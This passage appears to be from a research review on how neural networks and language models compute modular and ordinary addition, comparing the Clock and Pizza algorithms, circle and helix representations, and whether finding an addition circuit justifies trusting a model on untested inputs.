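The setup for these networks differed from the 2023 experiment. They trained on 90% of the pairs instead of 80%, and the penalty on large weights was 25 times as strong with learned attention as with constant attention. The match between the two transformers may depend on these choices.

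The method also assumes simple neurons when it infers phases from the peaks. A large number of Clock-like neurons would still have been detectable. A neuron that received only a wave in a + b would be equally active on all pairs with the same sum, so its recorded peak could be at any of them, and many such neurons would have scattered the peaks far from a = b. But a weak wave in a + b, added to a simple neuron, could easily have gone unnoticed.

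### The shape of later layers

The researchers used Betti numbers, which count a shape's connected pieces, loops and enclosed hollow spaces, for networks with one to three layers. A disc has Betti numbers (1, 0, 0), a circle (1, 1, 0) and a torus (1, 2, 1). Across 100 random seeds per network, the first layer was usually a disc in both transformers and in the network that adds embeddings, and usually a torus in the side-by-side network. Later layers were circles or discs, with fewer discs under learned attention than under constant attention.

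For a single frequency, Betti numbers can't distinguish the Clock's logits from the Pizza's, because both form a shape with one piece and one loop. The Clock's logits lie on a thin circle. The Pizza's form a wide ring because their size varies with a − b, and for p = 59 the hole's radius is only 2.7% of the ring's outer radius. Under Zhong and colleagues' definitions, the two algorithms differ in the width of the ring, which Betti numbers don't measure.

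The software also had trouble detecting small holes. When the researchers checked apparent discs in the logits by hand, all of them were rings with holes the software had missed. A Pizza's ring has a small hole, so the extra discs under constant attention may reflect the difference that the paper denies.

### Two inputs side by side

Zhong and colleagues also trained networks that receive the two embeddings side by side. Most had no circular embeddings, and their correct logits depended little on a − b. One network that did have circles produced a pattern similar but not identical to the Clock's, which the researchers left for later study.

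The torus explains much of this. In the side-by-side network that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined, four directions each accounted for about 25% of the variance, as independent phases would predict. Suppose that each neuron's output phase is φ + χ, and that both input phases are evenly spread. Averaging over all the neurons then gives the logit

(4/(3π²)) · cos(w(a+b−c))

The network's logits follow the Clock's formula, which doesn't depend on a − b, even though the network has no attention and nothing multiplies a and b before the ReLU. Logits alone therefore can't establish that a network has the Clock's circle inside it.

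### The 2023 measures again

Gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance clearly distinguished the original pair, which is odd if the two transformers are the same. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recalculated both measures and found that the two networks without attention were at opposite extremes, while the two transformers overlapped. They conclude that the measures only detect whether φ and χ agree. Learned attention makes it easier for the phases to differ, so networks with it have a wider range of scores.

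Their tables support this less well than their text suggests. Using the same kind of distance as above, constant and learned attention were 0.208 apart for distance irrelevance and 0.775 apart for gradient symmetricity. They describe the distance between the two as small in the text, but label 0.775 a very strong difference in the table. Gradient symmetricity evidently separates many of the networks, but not all.

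It's hard to see how phases alone could produce a gap of 0.775 when the phase distributions were so similar. Perhaps small phase differences are consistent within each network but get lost when neurons from hundreds of networks are pooled. Or the gradients may respond to learned attention itself, as Zhong and colleagues intended.

The same appendix concludes that both transformers are "far from vector addition", although the main text identifies their first layers with the vector-addition disc. These transformers read the answer at the position of b, so b reaches the neurons both through attention and by a direct path that a lacks. This path may explain the discrepancy, because it can shift b's wave slightly even when attention is constant. The network that only adds the embeddings has no such path, and its phases match exactly.

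### What counts as the same algorithm

*The Geometry and Topology of Modular Addition Representations*, by Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, calls the Clock and Pizza circuits equivalent. But another abstract by the same group, *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, reports both in each architecture, with Pizza-like neurons in the first layer and Clock-like interactions in later layers and in the logits. The second description is easier to defend, but it implies that the Clock does occur naturally, only later in the network.

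In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, published a few months earlier, McCracken and colleagues had still called Pizza and Clock circuits "very different" implementations of one scheme. They used the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the algorithm it uses and its physical implementation. They placed their unifying scheme at the first level, where two networks can agree and still use different algorithms.

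Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also propose that all four architectures approximate one map, which takes the positions of a and b on their circles to the position of a + b. But any network with circular embeddings and circular logits has to approximate this map if it adds correctly. At this level, the networks are the same because they all add correctly, which checking every input already shows.

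Sun and Toneva define sameness relative to a chosen level of detail, and they show that a definition without one has absurd consequences. Sameness also depends on which translations between networks we allow. Palumbo and colleagues discuss a system that computes 1/x for a positive number x, and a description of it that has x where the system has 1/x. Each value determines the other, so a standard intervention test accepts the description as perfect. The description fails if we allow only linear translations.

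The disc and the Clock's circle differ even without that restriction. The midpoint between two points on a circle determines both points, though not which is a and which is b, while the Clock's point determines only their sum. A network with a disc in its first layer therefore keeps information that a network with the Clock's circle there would have discarded.

The answer therefore changes with what is compared:

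| What is compared | Constant and learned attention | Added and side-by-side embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Table of answers | Same | Same |
| Shape of the first layer's inputs | Nearly the same | Disc and torus |
| Number of loops in the logits | Same | Same |
| Effect of a − b on the correct logit | Stronger with constant attention | Stronger with added embeddings |

The new evidence clearly conflicts with only one of the 2023 claims, which is that learned attention gives the neurons the sum of the two angles. In the published network, attention gives them something very close to the midpoint.

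The 2023 results for the logits still hold. If the correct logit has a similar spread at every value of a − b, a distance irrelevance of 0.17 means that a − b accounts for roughly 97% of the variance in that logit, and 0.85 means roughly 28%. So a − b matters in both networks, as Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues say, but much more in one than in the other. Zhong and colleagues defined the Pizza by its logits, and by that definition the two networks still differ.

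The comparison of constant and learned attention now supports the second view less strongly than it first seemed to. Both networks may start from the same midpoint and differ in how their later steps correct the Pizza's weak pairs. The new paper supplies a better example. Networks that add the embeddings and networks that receive them side by side can both learn every sum, but their first layers contain a disc and a torus, respectively. We can't tell which shape a network contains from its table of answers, but we largely can from its architecture, so this example doesn't show that a single architecture can produce both.

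### An experiment that could settle the rest

The open question is how much learned attention contributes by multiplying. Researchers could measure this by fitting the closest function of the form g(a) + h(b) to each first-layer neuron's input over all 3,481 pairs. The fit would be perfect for a disc or a torus. For the Clock's circle, it would explain none of the variation, because cos(w(a+b)) averages to zero over b for every a. Unlike the phase comparison, this test doesn't depend on the neurons being simple.

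A second step would be to freeze the attention weights at their averages and run every input again. If learned attention is only incidental to a Pizza, the logits should hardly change. If it corrects the Pizza's weak pairs, the correct logit should depend more strongly on a − b after freezing, and the network should fail on numbers nearly opposite each other on the circle when the embedding has only one circle left. Both kinds of transformer would need the same training settings, preferably with several strengths of weight decay.

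Sun and Toneva's method could then compare whole networks. It measures how well a linear map converts each network's activity into the other's. Testing both directions matters here because a linear map can turn the torus into the disc but not the disc into the torus. Sun and Toneva have also tried the method on trained language models that fill in a name, as in "John gave the drink to". Earlier work had found different circuits for this task in two model families, GPT-2 and Pythia. The average similarity was 0.13 between the families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. For modular addition, the side-by-side network would be a useful reference point because its first layer is known to differ from that of the others.

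## Does the lesson hold where the inputs cannot all be checked?

A language model accepts any text, so nobody can run it on every input. If knowing the algorithm matters most where a full check is impossible, what researchers learned from networks with 3,481 or 12,769 possible inputs should help with language models. Addition is the natural task for testing this, because language models also add numbers.

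Language models mostly add without a modulus, but ordinary addition contains modular addition. The last digit of a sum is the sum modulo 10, and whether the sum is even depends on the sum modulo 2. Circles could therefore be useful here too. Research on language models describes a circle by its period, the number of steps it takes to go around it once. On a circle of period 10, the numbers 7, 17 and 27 fall on the same point.

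### The findings of 2024 and 2025

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024), Zhou, Fu and colleagues found such periodic patterns in GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, after training it further to add two numbers, each up to 260. There are 68,121 such pairs, and a computer could easily check them all. The researchers held back a tenth of the pairs for testing, and the model got 99.74% of those right.

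Some layers raised the logits of all numbers near the answer. Others raised every number with the right remainder, for instance every even number. The researchers then filtered slow or fast waves out of the layers' outputs, where "fast" means a period of about 10 or less. These are the accuracies that remained:

| Waves removed | From attention layers | From MLP layers | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
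| Slow | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Fast | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The MLP layers supply the rough size of the answer, and the attention layers do most of the remainder calculation. The errors fit this division. Without slow waves in the MLP layers, answers were off by 10, 50 or 100 but kept the right last digit. Without fast waves in the attention layers, the errors were less than 6.

The same model trained only on sums, without first learning from text, had no such waves. Its accuracy was only 94.44%, and its wrong answers were often off by one. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) suggests why circles might be missing there. If a model has to write a long sum in several pieces, each piece is a sum modulo 1000, and circles form. If the whole sum fits in one piece, several strategies work, and the representation that appears depends haphazardly on the optimizer (the rule that updates the weights).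 So even if one model that adds has circles, another may not.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined three models without training them further: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and the models got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% right. They described a number a by nine values: a itself, and the cosine and sine of 2πa/T for the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call this shape a helix because a line combined with a circle makes one.

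To test the description, they used patching, which copies internal activity from one run of a model into another. They ran GPT-J on two sums with different first numbers, copied the activity for that number from one run into the other, and measured how much the logit of the matching answer rose. The real activity raised it by up to 8.34. The nine-value description raised it by up to 7.21, or 86% as much, compared with 3.09 for a polynomial with nine terms. These figures cover only sums that GPT-J got right.

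In GPT-J, MLP layers 14 to 18 build the helix for a + b, and later layers turn it into an answer. Formulas fitted to about 1% of the neurons did roughly 75% as well as those neurons' real activity. Kantamneni and Tegmark call the procedure the Clock, but they could not isolate the step that combines the two numbers. The Pizza algorithm also ends at the position of a + b, so reaching that position doesn't show which algorithm the model used. Kantamneni and Tegmark found weaker evidence for Llama, which they suspect also uses other methods.

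When GPT-J gave a wrong number, it was 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. The logits seem to explain this pattern. They rise and fall with period 10, so the numbers 10 above and 10 below the correct answer also score highly, and they slope downwards overall, which favours the smaller one. A failure to carry is a less likely explanation, because these errors were no more common when the last digits added up to more than 10.

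In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced individual prompts through Claude 3.5 Haiku. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes their findings for 36 + 59. One pathway estimated that the sum was around 92, another used the last digits to determine that it ended in 5, and together they gave 95. When asked for its method, the model described the schoolbook procedure of carrying the one, so its explanation could not replace tracing the computation. The tracing uses an approximate copy of the model and covers one prompt at a time, so it does not give a success rate over a range of sums.

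Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues proposed a rival account, in which models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single algorithm. On this view, many neurons each apply a rule of thumb to a limited range of numbers. Queloz and Beckmann reply that heuristics can be parts of a sound procedure, as they are for 36 + 59. That seems right for the sums people have tested. The disagreement matters more for untested sums, because a rule that covers only some numbers gives no reason to expect right answers for the rest.

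### One set of neurons for sums, months and hours

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that when Llama-3.1-8B is asked "What month is six months after August?", it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using circles that suit decimal numbers, and converts 14 into February only in later layers. The model also represents the months on a circle of twelve, so anyone who knew the small networks would have expected it to go six steps round that circle instead.

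The researchers ran every question in their chosen range: 288 about months, 98 about weekdays, 1,152 about hours and 10,000 plain sums. Llama got 97.2% of the sums right but only 65.3% of the months, 71.4% of the weekdays and 70.8% of the hours. On the month questions, it was right every time the total stayed within 12, as in four months after January, but only 55% of the time when the total went past 12, as in four months after November. These answers alone are evidence against the idea that Llama adds months by moving around a circle of twelve, because going past 12 would not make a question harder on a circle.

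Patching at layer 18, where the model combines its two inputs, gave more direct evidence. When the researchers copied the relevant activity from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. Across months, weekdays and hours, these transfers produced the predicted answer at least 40% of the time. Copying from a question about months into a plain sum produced the predicted total in more than 60% of cases and never produced a month.

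That figure includes cases where the model gave 114 instead of 14. Feucht and colleagues suggest that questions about months never require the hundreds digit. The circles have periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which all divide 100, so 14 and 114 share a point on every circle. Something other than exact circles must therefore supply the hundreds digit when Llama adds 60 and 54.

The researchers traced much of the addition to 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in layer 18's MLP. Each neuron works with one period. Two of them track whether the sum is odd or even, and removing just those two shifted probability towards neighbouring answers with the wrong parity. Llama's neurons differ from the ReLU neurons of the small networks because each multiplies two values computed from its input. On the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons took one value mostly from the starting time and the other mostly from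 the number of hours to add. This gives the model a direct way to carry out the Clock's multiplication step.

The table shows the model's accuracy after changes to layer 18, with the rest of the model left alone. For months and hours, it covers additions of up to one full cycle. (Some of the unchanged accuracies are slightly lower than in the paper's main test.)

| Question | Unchanged | Only the 28 neurons kept | The 28 neurons removed |
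|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sums | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% |
| Months, standard wording | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% |
| Months, asked about a birthday | 50.8% | 51.5% | 34.1% |
| Months, asked about a pregnancy | 18.8% | 27.1% | 13.2% |
| Hours, standard wording | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% |
| Hours, asked about a flight | 39.5% | 20.3% | 23.0% |

In the standard wordings, the 28 neurons account for most of this layer's contribution to the answer. Without them, the model still got 24.1% of sums right, compared with 0.5% for guessing, so it has other ways to reach an answer. When only these neurons were left, most errors were on sums of two large numbers, so the researchers think they missed some neurons with long periods.

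The researchers' account of weekdays is also unfinished. One experiment works best if Monday counts as 5, and another works best if Saturday counts as 0, which would make Monday 2. The researchers admit this is messy and claim only that the same neurons matter for weekdays too.

Part of the lesson from small networks carried over. Llama uses several circles at once, and their near misses cancel much as they do for p = 59. But the periods come from the way people write numbers, not from the cycle in the question, so someone who knew how small networks add modulo 12 would have guessed wrong about months.

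### Addition inside other tasks and other models

Other researchers have kept the networks small and made the task larger. Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, trained a two-layer transformer on sequences such as "c = 1, b = 17, a = 42, b + 19", with addition modulo 59. The network has to look up the value of b before it can add. The researchers left about 30% of the number pairs out of training in every form, and the network still correctly answered 99.4% of test cases with those pairs. It correctly answered 99.6% when a variable appeared in a position it had never occupied in training.

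The same mechanism appears in the last MLP layer. Attention finds the two numbers, whether the sequence gives them directly or through variables, and adds their contributions. Each neuron then receives the sum of two waves, one for each number. Because both numbers go through the same weights, the layer starts from the midpoint used by the Pizza algorithm rather than the sum of angles used by the Clock algorithm.

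A full check of one part of a network can cover many more inputs to the whole network. The researchers isolated the addition step and ran it on all 3,481 pairs of numbers, and it made about two mistakes, an accuracy of 99.94%. The whole network has far more inputs. With 12 variables and 59 numbers, there are about 144 billion ways to write four assignments, even before the question is added. If attention always delivers the right two numbers to the addition step, the 3,481 results hold for all of those contexts.

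The evidence for that "if" comes from sampled sequences, in which the input to the MLP layer was almost exactly the sum of the right two contributions. The researchers analyzed only one training run in detail, though they expect other runs to give the same result.

*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a diffusion model, which makes a picture by gradually removing noise. The model receives pictures of two letters, which stand for numbers from 0 to 22, and has to draw the letter for their sum modulo 23. When each letter has one fixed picture, there are only 529 possible pairs, and the model shows grokking, as the p = 113 network did.

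The diffusion model's attention layer contained waves at the frequencies 1, 3, 7 and 9. Products of a wave in a and a wave in b dominated the next layer's activity just before its non-linear function, in the combinations the Clock's formulas require. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues thought attention in ordinary small transformers multiplies too weakly for this. The diffusion model therefore looks like a better example of the Clock than the network that gave the algorithm its name, although this evidence comes from fitting waves to the activity.

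Each letter has 256 different pictures, which makes about 35 million pairs of pictures. Every drawing also starts from fresh random noise, so nobody could list all the inputs. Kim and colleagues found that the model works out the arithmetic early in the drawing process and then refines the picture.

### From a circuit to untested inputs

Queloz and Beckmann argue that finding a general circuit for addition in a model is a reason to trust that model on sums nobody has tried. Their main example is a doctor deciding whether to believe a model's diagnosis of an unusual case. The model's past successes help only if the earlier cases were relevantly similar, and the doctor may not know which cases those are without already knowing the disease. The model's internal organisation, however, stays the same from one case to the next. If it includes a procedure that follows the structure of the problem,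 the doctor has a reason for trust that a test score can't provide.

They give Llama's addition neurons as an example, and they expect the model to handle unseen additions "insofar as that circuit continues to be recruited and to control outputs".

The 28 neurons matter in all the wordings in the table, yet accuracy on months drops from 81.3% to 18.8% when the question concerns a pregnancy. On the question about a flight, the model did slightly worse with only these neurons kept than with them removed. Every number pair in these experiments could be checked, but not every way of asking about it, and a change of wording was enough to make the model fail.

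Llama can also add correctly and still give the wrong answer. Feucht and colleagues copied activity from questions about months that the model had got wrong, and the correct total came out in 63% of cases. For example, the correct total for twenty months after October is 30. The mistake therefore often happens later, when the model converts the total into a month, and the researchers haven't analysed that step. Someone who had seen only the addition circuit would have been too confident in the model's answers to these questions.

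Queloz and Beckmann collect similar failures from other tasks. A model trained on taxi routes contained an accurate map of Manhattan but failed to track its position on the map when the destination was twice as far away as in training. Another model had two mechanisms for balancing parentheses, and the unreliable one outweighed the reliable one. Strengthening the reliable one raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%. A circuit may also stay inactive outside a certain range of inputs.

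If a known circuit is inactive, the answer may still come from another sound one. Twenty searches of GPT-2 for a circuit that could do one task found several with little overlap. When researchers excluded any of the connections that had seemed essential, the model had another route. Checking whether a familiar circuit is active therefore does not prove the answer right or wrong.

They conclude that a sound circuit gives a reason for trust that applies only within a stated range of inputs and conditions, and that further evidence can overturn. One such condition is whether the model may write out intermediate steps, which can change what it can do. The studies of addition above mostly concern answers given without these steps.

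Finding the circuit doesn't establish that it will be in control on untested inputs. Researchers can sample new inputs, in which case much of the evidence comes from the sample, or they can explain what brings the circuit into use, as Exoo and colleagues did by tracing how attention finds the numbers. The second option is more promising, but their network had two layers and a fixed format for its questions. A guarantee of the kind that compact proofs provide would also be enough, if anyone could produce one for a model of this size. Barez and colleagues are similarly unsure whether current mechanistic methods are enough for the serious failures that behavioural tests miss.

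Knowing the circuit still has one practical advantage, which is that researchers can look at a model's internal activity on a new input without knowing the correct answer. This hardly matters for sums, which a calculator can check, but it could matter a great deal for a diagnosis. On Llama's month problems, though, a monitor that checked only for a correct total would have approved many wrong answers.

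### What a successful prediction would look like

In a convincing test, researchers would use the mechanism to predict how the network behaves on a set of inputs too large to list, before running it on any of them. The prediction should be more specific than "accuracy will stay high", because past accuracy already suggests that. Ideally, it would identify specific mistakes the network will make.

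The network of Exoo and colleagues would allow such a test. The isolated addition step gets about two of the 3,481 pairs wrong. These are presumably one pair in both orders, because the step adds the two numbers' contributions. The mechanism implies that the whole network should usually fail whenever the question comes down to that pair, regardless of the variable names or the rest of the sequence. A few thousand random sequences would be enough to check this.

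Zhou and colleagues studied models whose internals they could not inspect and found that the errors of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were all multiples of 10, as were 87% of PaLM-2's. We would expect this if the models got the remainders right and the rough size of the answer wrong. But any method that works digit by digit would also make errors that are multiples of 10 when it got the tens digit wrong, so the pattern doesn't show that the models use circles.

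Kim and colleagues used an internal measurement to estimate when their diffusion model stops doing arithmetic. They also put a wrong letter into the drawing at different stages and recorded the point after which the model could no longer correct it. The internal estimate accounted for 84% of the variation in that point. This links the inside of a model to its behaviour on inputs that nobody could list, though the link concerns when errors become permanent, not which sums go wrong.

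Long sums may be the most promising case, since there are about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of ten-digit numbers, too many to check. *Close enough?* (2026), a paper on multiplication errors, describes two relevant findings by other researchers. One is that a model's accuracy in arithmetic can be predicted from how closely its internal representation of the answer follows a wave. The other is that errors in ten-digit addition tend to be off by one, because noise pushes an internal signal for the carry across the boundary between two digits. Neither finding, as described there, is a prediction of which particular sums will fail. The second could be used to make one, since the sums most at risk should be those whose lower digits barely produce a carry or barely miss one.
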